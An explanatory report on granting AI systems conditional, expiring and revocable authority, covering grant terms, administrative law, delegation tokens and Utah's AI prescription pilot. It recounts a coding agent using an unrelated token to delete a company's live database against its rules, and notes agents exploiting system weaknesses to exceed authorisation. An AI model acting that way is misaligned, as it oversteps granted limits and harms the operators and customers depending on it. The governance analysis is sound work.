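# Conditional, time-limited and revocable authority for AI systems

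## What it means to give authority that can be taken back

Companies and public bodies have begun to let AI systems make decisions that take effect without a person confirming each one. A system may pay an insurance claim, renew a prescription or change a live database. Authority is permission to make such decisions, and a grant is the act or document that gives this permission and states its limits. The grantor is the person, company or public body that gives the authority, and the operator is the company or agency that runs the system and is responsible for it. An insurer that automates its own claims desk is both, while a government that licenses a company's driverless taxis is only the grantor.

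In this sense, a system holds authority when it commits resources or changes the state of its environment, not when it only advises. Bucci and Lu draw this boundary in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group.

The grantor has to decide before it knows how reliable the system is, and tests provide only limited evidence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI agents, points out that one completed task shows that a system can do the task but reveals little about how often it fails. It adds that a benchmark can measure success while leaving out real credentials and the people whom the decisions affect. Small tests can also miss failures by chance. A system that gets 1% of cases wrong has a 37% chance of passing a 100-case test without an error, and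 one that gets 2% wrong has a 13% chance.

An AI system's reliability can also change after it is given authority. The operator may swap the model, edit its instructions or connect a new tool, or only the surroundings may change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose evaluation assumed certain levels of volatility, liquidity and data quality. A severe market disruption invalidates those assumptions, so the case for letting the agent trade alone no longer holds, even though its model, strategy and credentials have not changed.

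Employers face a similar problem with staff, and they rely on professional norms, supervision and the employee's fear of losing a job or a reputation. Shajari argues that few of these safeguards carry over to software. An employee who notices something odd may hold back from an action the rules allow, but an organisation cannot assume that an AI agent will, so it has to build more of the control into the grant of authority itself.

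### Authority, capability and access

Capability is being able to do something. Access is having the technical means, such as a password, a connection or an account. Computer scientists often use "capability" to mean an unforgeable token that gives its bearer specific permissions, a usage that *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces to Dennis and Van Horn. Here, such a token is a form of access. Authority is separate from both capability and access, and an incident in April 2026 shows how much the three can differ.

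On 24 April an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version separate from the one customers use, when it hit a credential problem. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, a single command that deleted the database in nine seconds.

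The agent had the capability to delete the database, since it could compose a valid command. It also had access. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token covered everything in the customer's account, the broadest scope that Railway offers. But the agent lacked authority, because nobody had told it to delete a database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, but those rules were text supplied to the agent. Railway's servers received a valid token with a valid command and ran the command, as they would have for a routine deployment script.

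Crane and Railway both have an interest in defending their conduct, and their accounts differ on the backups. Crane said that the command had erased them. Railway, which later restored the data, said that the command had only made them look unavailable. Neither disputes that the agent had access to far more than its task required. Bucci and Lu warn that where authorisation checks are missing or incomplete, a system is limited only by what it can technically do, whatever the terms of its permission. The same gap can exist without AI. Amazon rejected a Financial Times report that blamed AI for an interruption to one of its cloud services. It attributed the fault to a misconfigured role and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same interruption.

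Withdrawing an AI system's authority achieves little unless its access ends too, because withdrawal alone doesn't change what the system can do. If PocketOS had announced an hour earlier that the agent's authority was over, the token would still have worked.

### Five options besides yes and no

A grantor has five options between refusing authority and granting it outright. They differ most in what happens when everyone is busy, absent or unaware.

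| Option | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Attach conditions | Software that checks each decision, or a person who spots a breach and responds | A software check still blocks the decision; a condition on paper leaves the system deciding in breach of it |
| Set an end date (expiry) | Whoever wants the authority to continue | Authority ends |
| Narrow the scope, volume or independence of decisions | The grantor, or an automatic trigger tied to a measured event | The system keeps its wider authority |
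| Suspend | The grantor or a trigger, and later someone to lift or extend the stop | Authority continues; once a suspension is in place, a fixed one runs out and an indefinite one stays |
| Revoke | The grantor, by a deliberate decision | Authority continues |

Time-limited authority always ends, even if the grantor stops paying attention, whereas conditional or revocable authority may then continue by default.

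Breaching a condition can either stop authority automatically or give someone grounds to change or withdraw it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for authorising AI agents, defines conditional delegation as authority that the delegate may exercise only while a stated condition holds, such as the region being the EU. It treats a time limit as a special case of such a condition. Under this definition, the authority stops automatically when the condition no longer holds. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a self-driving vehicle that stops meeting a requirement of its authorisation remains authorised until the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, acts. The breach gives the minister grounds to vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement.

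Under the same statute, a permit for a driverless passenger service must specify how long it is valid. The maximum is five years, and the first pilot permits will run for roughly 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). The authorisation of the vehicle itself must specify the locations and circumstances in which it can drive itself, but the Act's list of required contents does not include an end date. Vehicle authorisation is not yet in operation; CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) puts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

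Narrowing authority requires distinguishing the ceiling, the most authority a system may ever hold under its grant, from effective authority, what it may do now. Shajari defines one state of authority as no more permissive than another if it is no wider in any dimension, so that every request permitted under the first is also permitted under the second. Cutting a claims system's limit from £500 to £200 per claim is a narrowing. Raising the limit from £500 to £1,000 while confining the system to motor claims is neither a narrowing nor a widening, because the system may now decide motor claims between £500 and £1,000 but may no longer decide other kinds of claim.

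Suspension suits the period when the evidence is incomplete. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the Secretary of State may suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone if an enquiry is to follow. The suspension may outlast the enquiry only for as long as it takes to act on the result. Revocation is a more serious step, and the minister may withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement only if satisfied that a ground for doing so exists. A grant of authority that cannot be revoked is different in kind from one that can. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that act inside a person's online accounts, compares delegation without effective revocation to handing over the account.

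### Where the designs come from

Most of these arrangements predate AI agents. Agency law concerns one party acting for another. Contract law has a related idea of delegation, which *Overlaying Governance* borrows, in which a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate performs it, and an obligee is entitled to the performance. When an insurer delegates decisions to software, for example, the policyholder is the obligee and is still owed a correct decision. Administrative law contributes licences with conditions, and staged licensing adds the practice of granting limited authority first. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick welcomed Britain's permit scheme for automated passenger services, in force since 15 May 2026, because it reassesses operators periodically and lengthens permits as confidence grows (University of Warwick, *WMG professor comments on the Automated Vehicles (Permits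 for Automated Passenger Services)*, 2026). Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals applies staging to medicine. Computer security contributed tokens with limited permissions and, later, systems that recheck permission during use. Recent work on AI agents combines these parts. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one design that tracks an agent's history and budget to reject forbidden combinations of actions, and another that can cancel a single link in a chain of delegations. The evidence for the newer designs is thin. Zhu and Cai regard the proposed frameworks for authenticated delegation as early research, and Shajari tested the trading design only against a simulated broker.

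### Why a revocable grant can be worth making

A hypothetical insurer's claims system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Each of those ten wrong decisions causes £20 of harm, for a total of £200 a day. The figures are illustrative, but they make it possible to calculate the cost of delay.

Suppose, for this comparison only, that the system saves £400 a day in staff time. If its error rate is 1%, its errors do £200 of harm a day, leaving a net gain of £200. If the rate is 5%, the harm is £1,000 a day and the net loss is £600. The insurer has not yet run the system on live claims and thinks the two rates equally likely. If it had to commit for a year, its expected loss would be £73,000, and it should refuse. If it can withdraw after ten days on finding that the rate is 5%, its expected gain is £33,500. This is £36,500 from the good case minus £3,000 from the bad one, each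 weighted by its 50% probability. These figures leave out the mistakes human claims handlers make.

In general, let *p* be the chance that the system is reliable, *g* the daily gain if it is, *l* the daily loss if it is not, *T* the length of the grant in days and *d* the number of days before an unreliable system's authority is withdrawn. An irrevocable grant is worth *T*[*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*], and a revocable one is worth *pgT* − (1 − *p*)*ld*. The option to withdraw adds (1 − *p*)*l*(*T* − *d*), which shrinks with each day of delay. In the insurer's case, the trial stops being worthwhile if withdrawal takes more than about 121 days.

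The trial is useful because it produces information that the insurer could not get beforehand. *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* (Future Transport News, 2026) reports that the British government likewise intends its self-driving pilot to gather evidence from real operations. Often the insurer should first run the system silently beside its human handlers to learn the error rate at no risk to claimants. But a silent run cannot show how people behave once the system's decisions take effect, for example whether some claimants learn which wording gets a claim paid. Information from any trial is valuable only if it could change what the grantor does next.

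The argument rests on three assumptions: that somebody notices failures, that withdrawal is quick, and that the harm done in the meantime is tolerable.

Noticing is harder than the arithmetic suggests, because a claimant whom the system wrongly refuses may not appeal, and one whom it wrongly pays has no reason to write in. A clerk who rechecked 20 decisions a day would find about one error a day at the 5% rate and one every five days at the 1% rate, so it would take some days to tell the two apart. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), says that the difficulty of checking results depends on the task: a formal proof is easy to verify, while open-ended research needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. Having the system grade itself is a poor way to avoid that expense because, as Zhu and Cai warn, the same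 errors then affect both the work and the check.

Faster withdrawal shortens the exposure window, the time between the start of a failure and the moment the system can no longer act. For the insurer, each extra day at the 5% rate costs £1,000 in harm. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for any person to have plausibly stepped in. Even prompt withdrawal can miss actions already under way. Shajari describes a trading agent that queues an order under one limit. Unless something rechecks the order at the last step, a worker process submits it after the limit has fallen. Bucci and Lu consider some race between revocation and action unavoidable, and advise deciding in advance whether actions under way may finish. Withdrawal also requires a fallback, a person, rule or simpler system that can take over the decisions. An insurer that has dismissed its claims handlers may be unable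 to revoke the system's authority without leaving claims undecided.

Whether the interim harm is tolerable depends on its size and on whether anyone can undo it. The insurer's errors are small and separate, and a later payment can correct most of them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible actions, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an external email, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. If one decision can do more damage than the whole trial could earn, the power to revoke authority after the first failure offers very little protection. Railway addressed the harm itself by changing its programming interface to hold every deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer can reverse it.

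The £33,500 combines the insurer's savings with its claimants' losses, so it doesn't show whether the trial is tolerable for the claimants, who never agreed to it. Zhu and Cai argue that such people need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy, because they bear the consequences of a delegation they did not make.

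## Scope, limits and conditions of a grant

The wording of a grant largely determines how much harm a system can do before anyone withdraws its authority. If the insurer wrote only "the system may decide claims", the system could pay any sum to anyone, or pass the work to another company's software, without exceeding its authority. A usable grant specifies seven matters. The table gives invented terms for the claims system, assuming that the insurer's board sets them and its claims department runs the system.

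| Matter | Term in the claims grant | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Pay, refuse or refer motor and home claims | Nobody can tell use from misuse |
| Excluded actions | Never change a customer's bank details | The system changes them as a step towards paying a claim |
| Volume and value | £500 a claim, 1,000 decisions and £150,000 a day | One fault repeats without limit |
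| Duties to report | The department sends the board an error rate every Friday | The board learns of failures from complaints |
| Cases for a human | Injuries, suspected fraud, refusals above £200 | The system decides the cases it handles worst |
| Further delegation | Another program may read documents but may not decide | Software that nobody assessed decides claims |
| Who may change the terms | The department may tighten them; only the board may loosen them | The department raises its own limits |

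A grant needs limits on both value and volume, because neither is enough alone. If an insurer caps each claim at £500 but sets no daily total, a fault or a fraud ring could draw £500,000 in a day, while ordinary errors cause £200 of harm a day. The daily total cuts that worst case by 70%. The insurer also needs a limit per claimant, or someone can split a £900 claim into two of £450.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) write in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that development teams often bury such terms in prompts and tool settings. They propose gathering them in one document, an Agentic Delegation Policy, with six parts: purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance, and evolution. The authority part sorts actions into three tiers. An agent may take autonomous actions on its own, may only propose advisory actions for a human to approve, and may never take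 prohibited actions, whatever its instructions. In their hospital example, an agent that prepares patients for discharge may read a chart and compare medication lists on its own, may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and may never sign a discharge order.

The policy also sets stop conditions, which are not among the seven matters above. The discharge agent must stop if missing chart data stay unresolved for two hours. Arora and colleagues consider leaving out such conditions a common source of runaway behaviour, because the agent will then "keep trying" by default. Two senior practitioners advised on the policy, but nobody has yet tested it on a working system.

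### The five attachments in German permit law

Section 36 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has the clearest legal list of terms an authority may attach to a permit. It covers permits for people and companies, not instructions to software, so suppose a regulator licenses the insurer to run the claims system.

| Attachment | Example for the claims system | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The permit runs from 1 March to 31 August | Authority ends on the date |
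| Condition | The permit ends if the system loses its connection to the fraud register | Authority ends when the event happens |
| Reserved power of revocation | The regulator may revoke if complaints double | Authority continues until the regulator decides |
| Obligation | The insurer must have a clerk recheck 20 decisions a day | Authority continues despite a breach |
| Reserved power to add obligations | The regulator may later demand more rechecks | Nothing changes until the regulator uses the power |

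According to BMI's *Administrative Procedures Act* (1976), a summary from Germany's interior ministry, every German state either repeats the federal act largely word for word or refers to it. The list therefore applies well beyond federal agencies.

Durner (2024) points out in *Nebenbestimmungen zum Verwaltungsakt* that the uncertain event on which a condition depends can be the holder's own conduct, which makes conditions easy to confuse with obligations. "The insurer shall report its error rate every Friday" is an obligation, while "the permit lapses on any Friday by which no report has arrived" is a condition, though both require the same report. The permit's validity does not depend on whether the holder fulfils an obligation, as Markard explains in her teaching notes, *Nebenbestimmungen zum Verwaltungsakt*. Where the wording is unclear, the University of Trier's *Nebenbestimmungen* advises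 reading the term as an obligation, which is usually the milder of the two. A regulator that wants authority to end automatically must therefore word the term clearly as a condition.

If reporting is an obligation, the system keeps running until the regulator reacts to a missing report, and at a 5% error rate a two-week delay costs £14,000. Making it a condition means that a broken mail server on a Friday afternoon stops 1,000 decisions a day from a system that may be working well. Conditions suit events that nearly always signal danger, such as losing the fraud register. Reporting duties work better as obligations, backed by a reserved power to revoke the grant.

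Durner explains that reserving the power to revoke a permit prevents the holder from acquiring a legally protected reliance on it, and that the reservation is itself a ground for revocation. An insurer that dismissed its claims handlers in reliance on the permit would have a weaker complaint if the regulator had reserved that power from the start.

The £500 limit is not among the five attachments because it defines what the permit covers. The Trier notes treat such terms as part of the permit's content, which the holder cannot challenge separately. A £600 payment would therefore fall outside the permit, whereas a late report would breach a duty under a permit that remains valid.

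Under Section 36, if the applicant has a legal right to the permit, the authority may add an attachment only where a law allows it or where it ensures that the permit's legal requirements are met. The section also bars any attachment that defeats the permit's purpose. A regulator that licensed automatic payment and then required a person to confirm every payment would arguably break that rule.

### Whether a public body may hand a decision to a machine

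A private insurer can automate its own decisions, subject to contract, insurance and data-protection law. But a public body first needs to know whether it may let anything else use its powers, because a legislature gave them to that body in particular.

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer 2026, *Germany*). If the claims system worked for a benefits office, such a provision could let it pay a fixed allowance to everyone who meets listed criteria, but not decide who deserves a discretionary hardship payment. The tax code is more permissive and lets tax offices make and amend assessments automatically unless something in the individual case calls for an official. Fraenkel-Haeberle and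 Langer report that authorities have barely used full automation in practice, partly because the rules are restrictive. The constitution also supports limits on automation. According to a summary by ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, Article 33(4) entrusts the regular exercise of sovereign authority, as a rule, to public servants.

British courts presume that whoever receives a statutory power must use it personally. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal relaxed this for ministers by allowing civil servants to decide in the minister's name, with the minister answering to Parliament for what they do. It is unclear how far that reasoning applies to software. For social security, Parliament settled this in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make the Secretary of State's decisions if an officer is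 responsible for its operation.

American law on delegation distinguishes mainly between insiders and outsiders. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court presumed that an agency may delegate decisions to its own subordinates, but not to outside parties unless Congress has authorised it. The Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators make certain decisions about competition between telephone companies. The court objected that delegating to outsiders makes it less clear who is accountable, though it accepted that outsiders may gather facts and give advice. The case did not concern software, and an agency that runs a model under its own rules can argue that the model is merely a tool. That argument is weaker if a vendor sets the decision criteria and the agency's staff can neither explain nor change them.

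All three systems keep responsibility with the body or its officers, for a practical reason as well as a constitutional one. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, another draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp observe that only the person or institution behind an agent, not the agent itself, can be sanctioned for misconduct. If responsibility moved to the software, an applicant who had wrongly lost a benefit would have no one to hold to account.

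Requiring a person to make the final decision does not necessarily limit the software's influence. German law places few restrictions on software that only makes recommendations, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may accept these uncritically and stop using the discretion the law gave them. A clerk who had to confirm all 1,000 of the claims system's decisions in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. In a case about Schufa, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks, the European Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if it largely determines whether the bank refuses credit, even when a person has a formal role. Data-protection law prohibits such automated decisions in principle. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite the objection that this test is harder to apply than asking whether a person took part,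 because influence is difficult to prove.

### Turning the terms into permissions

Written terms do not constrain software unless something checks them, as the PocketOS deletion showed. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose building the check on two protocols that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user authorise one online service to use data that another holds. For example, a user can let a calendar read flight times from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is.

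Under the proposal, the user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and signs a delegation token. This token refers to one token that identifies the user and another that identifies the agent. The delegation token can specify the agent's permitted scope, and it should include an expiry time or an address where a service can check for revocation. Any service the agent approaches can verify all of this before giving access. If the insurer's bank accepted such tokens, it could reject a £600 payment even after a fraudulent claimant had tricked the model into ordering it.

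A signature has to tie an authorisation to a particular request. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that signed the two as separate documents, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid authorisation. The designers fixed this by using a single signature over both.

South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which limits what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which limits the data and tools it may use. They recommend resource scoping as the foundation because ordinary software can enforce it exactly. Instructions in everyday language are easier to write, but terms such as "sensitive data" change meaning with context. In their combined design, a user writes, for example, that the agent may edit one project's folders but not the financial ones. A language model turns this into formal rules, which the user corrects and approves. South and colleagues leave the accuracy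 of that translation to future work.

Even perfect control over resources leaves part of the grant unenforced. The bank can check that a payment is £300 and that the payee is a policyholder, but not whether the car was really damaged. Bucci and Lu make the general point that a credential captures only part of the legal and organisational terms behind it, so a system can comply with its credential and still depart from what the grantor meant.

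### Passing authority on

An agent often gives part of its task to another agent. Suppose the claims system may read all claim files and pay up to £500, and it uses a second program to read a garage invoice. The second program needs access to one file for perhaps a minute, and no power to pay. Tomašev and colleagues would require the first agent to pass on only the strict subset of its permissions that the subtask needs. Permissions then shrink with each delegation, so an attacker who takes over the invoice reader can reach that one file but not the payment account.

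Bucci and colleagues set a looser minimum, under which a delegate may pass on everything it holds but nothing more. Their rule stops authority from growing, while the stricter one also limits what a compromised helper can do. They also argue against banning onward delegation. If the claims system cannot issue a smaller permission, its developers will be tempted to share its full credentials with the invoice reader, which is worse than delegating a limited permission.

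A grant can also be limited in time. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only when a task needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. A token that opens one claim file for a minute exposes far less than one that opens every file for a year. For routine, reversible work they accept standing permissions, because constant requests would slow the work and add little safety. They also suggest "meta-permissions", which govern what permissions an agent may pass on. An agent may be able to assess a claim but not to judge whether another agent is trustworthy, in which case an outside verifier would have to approve the transfer.

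The limits of a grant must reach whoever enforces them. Bucci and Lu want the terms of a delegation to be passed on with it, because a receiving system that sees only some of them may allow more than the grantor intended. Narrowing each permission also does not prevent an agent from combining several. For example, the customer-service team might give an agent permission to add payees, while the claims team gives it permission to make payments. The agent could then create a payee and pay it, which neither team intended.

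### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give these limits a mathematical form. Their delegation envelope is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking:

*D* = { *a* ∈ *A* : *σ*(*a*) ∧ *ε*(*a*) ∧ *π*(*a*) ∧ *ι*(*a*) }

Here *A* is the set of available actions. An action *a* belongs to the envelope only if it fits the task (*σ*), rests on permitted evidence (*ε*), follows a permitted procedure (*π*) and lies within the agent's institutional authority (*ι*).

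Their example is an agent that rebooks an employee's flight after a meeting moves. It must use the current travel policy and airline availability less than 15 minutes old. It may act alone only on domestic trips, in the same cabin, and for a fare increase of up to 200. Take one action, placing a hold on a replacement fare:

- Inside the envelope: the flight is domestic and costs 120 more. The agent places the hold and drafts a notice to the traveller.
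- At the boundary: the same flight costs 195 more. The agent asks first.
- Outside: the new flight is international. The agent must refer the matter to a person or do nothing.

The figures of 120 and 195 are illustrative. Under the formula alone, the 195 fare is within the grant, so the agent would not ask about it. To make the agent ask near the limit, the grantor must add a margin that covers, for example, every increase between 180 and 200.

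Real tests often depend on a model's reading of a document, so Armesto and Kolb add a version based on probability. The agent may act only if the probability that all four tests hold reaches a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. If the claims system is 97% sure of each test and the four are independent, it is only about 89% sure that all four hold, so a 95% threshold would send the claim to a person. The safeguard also relies on accurate probabilities. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend towards overconfidence, and an overconfident system would in effect have a wider envelope than it was granted.

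A company may allow someone to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a further test for the whole sequence of actions, which can cover the order of steps, separation of duties and cumulative risk. The insurer's daily total and its limit per claimant belong in this test, because checking each £450 payment separately would not reveal a split claim.

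The formula also helps decide who may change the terms. Stricter tests on the same set of actions can only narrow the agent's authority, so the insurer can safely let its claims department make such changes alone. Giving the system a new tool is different, even if the department tightens a limit at the same time, because the tool adds actions the board never considered. Armesto and Kolb have not tested their conceptual framework in a deployed system.

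### Can written limits cover an open-ended agent?

A language-model agent chooses its method while it works, and Bucci and Lu concede that policy writers may be unable to foresee which permissions it will need. The objection is that a written grant will therefore always be either too narrow for the agent to do its job or too broad to restrain it.

The usual approach is to deny by default. The grantor lists what the agent may do, and anything else is forbidden until a person approves it. South and colleagues describe a version in which every resource that is neither approved nor forbidden requires human approval. The grantor then only has to list what the task needs, rather than imagine every possible harm.

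How well this works depends on how many cases the agent refers to a person. If it refers 5% of the insurer's 1,000 daily cases and each takes ten minutes, the reviews take 8 hours and 20 minutes, about one handler's day. If the terms are so narrow that it refers 30%, the reviews take 50 hours. A single handler who tried to clear all 300 cases in 8 hours and 20 minutes would have 100 seconds for each. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users approve requests without reading them, and Bucci and colleagues add that tired users may grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions. They recommend matching the checks to the consequences of each action.

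Default denial also depends on how finely the grantor describes the permitted actions. The claims system can only pay, refuse or refer a claim, so a short list covers its actions. A coding agent may have a single permission, to run commands on a server, but that permission lets it test a program or delete a database. Tomašev and colleagues suggest permissions at the level of specific operations, such as reading certain rows of a database. This helps where designers can break a tool into such operations, though it leads to more requests for approval. It does not stop an attacker from tricking an agent into misusing an operation it needs. Nor does it stop an agent from bypassing the restrictions itself. Bucci and colleagues note documented cases of language-model agents that exceeded their authorisation by finding and exploiting weaknesses in the surrounding system.

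Refusing to act can also cause harm. Bucci and colleagues accept that some systems, such as those that give access in an emergency, should continue when they cannot check their authority, provided the designers justify the exception in advance. A grant for a hospital system needs to list these exceptions as carefully as the prohibited cases.

A grantor can sometimes avoid having to predict an agent's steps by not using an agent. Arora and colleagues ask teams to justify an agent against simpler designs before they build it. Their proposed code-review assistant fails four of six criteria, partly because its steps are largely predictable, and they choose a simpler language-model pipeline. But one criterion for using an agent is that nobody can reliably set out the steps beforehand, so prediction is hardest where an agent is most useful. Even then, the grantor can limit which accounts the agent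 reaches and how much it spends, and restrict it to actions that can be undone, without predicting its steps.

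## Widening authority in stages, and the evidence each stage needs

A grantor that is unsure how reliable an AI system is can give it little authority at first and widen that authority as evidence comes in. The grant has to specify what the system may do at each stage and what evidence is required to move to the next. Deciding what evidence to require is harder, as Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals shows.

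### The Utah prescription pilot

Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, asked Utah to let its software renew prescriptions, which normally requires a licensed clinician. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax rules for trials like this one, but only together with the agency that regulates the field, here the Division of Professional Licensing. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025 despite its title. The state promises not to enforce certain licensing rules against the AI renewals while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Patients who are harmed keep their right to sue.

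The grant lasts 12 months. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an attached list, which excludes controlled substances. It may not start a drug or change a treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the list has 191 drugs, including birth control and psychiatric medicines, and that Doctronic also left out all injectables.

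A patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle or an old label. The system looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent laboratory tests. If it judges a renewal appropriate under clinical guidelines, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It refers complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

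Physicians check this work in three phases, which differ in how many decisions they see and when.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before a renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The 250-patient threshold applies to all drugs combined, not to each class of drug. Doctronic must report every month how many requests the system accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints. Either the office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time for any reason, and Doctronic loses its protection when it receives notice.

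Schedule B, the part of the agreement that describes the phases, lists what to measure but sets no pass marks. Read literally, it moves the system to the next phase based only on the number of patients, so the 251st patient could receive a renewal that no physician has seen. The Utah Department of Commerce's later *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which the system must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins. The response sets no numerical threshold for consistent safety either.

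Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check on 10% of cases, while Schedule B requires a check on every decision for 1,000 patients. The office's director can amend the schedule in writing, so the difference could be a mistake or an amendment.

### What the first months showed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed two monthly reports and no serious safety incidents about three months after the January 2026 launch. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of the measurements of benefits for later phases.

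Results for the first five months followed in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then looked at those requests, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations justified and the rest overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state office as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

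The 97% figure is lenient because approval from either physician counts as success. Both physicians also worked from information that the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, both could approve a renewal that a fuller interview would have stopped. In May the state considered requiring access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board list improved requirements on records among the changes to the pilot.

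The 91% figure does not mean that 9% of renewals were wrong, because physicians also disagree among themselves. According to the same slides, they agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The pilot was still in phase one around August, seven months after it began.

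### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They also argued that every renewal is a fresh clinical decision, because someone has to check the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient may spend months or years on a poor treatment.

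The state refused the next day. Its main reason was that a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the ordinary standard of care. Officials added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that Doctronic reported monthly, and that if the pilot missed safety benchmarks, the office could change or cancel it. They said the board's role was advisory and invited the board to study the data. The department also told KUER that state law had not required it to consult the board (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*).

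The state's main reason applies only to phase one, but the board was worried about renewals without a physician, which begin in phase two. The American College of Physicians raised the same concern in its own letter, arguing that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The state will therefore face the dispute again when it decides whether to move beyond phase one.

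Suspending the pilot in phase one would probably have prevented little harm if the physicians were checking carefully, and it would have stopped the collection of evidence. But phase one was also the easiest time to improve that evidence. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree, told KUER that he saw flaws in how Doctronic collected data and wanted the state to suspend and redesign the programme. A pilot that exposes patients to some risk in order to learn something is hard to defend if its data are inadequate for that purpose.

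The board did gain influence afterwards. The office set up a joint working group with it, and the state removed at least one drug from the list. (The state's slides mention one; HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.)

The end date of the first term is less clear than most accounts suggest. The agreement runs for 12 months from the date of execution, and its last signature is dated 24 October 2025, so the first term appears to end in October 2026. Counting from the public announcement on 6 January 2026 would instead give January 2027. Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 months. HealthDay wrote on 4 November that the state had kept the programme, but did not mention an extension. If the term ends without one, the state can again enforce its licensing rules against AI renewals, and Doctronic has 30 days to file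 a final report. Either way, the pilot spent most of its first term in the first of three phases.

### How many clean cases a stage needs

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, counts the review of the first 250 patients among the pilot's meaningful safeguards. The review does protect those patients, but how much it reveals about later patients is a statistical question.

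If a system handles *n* independent cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system that fails in a fraction *p* of cases has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of handling all *n* without a failure. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which for small *p* is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

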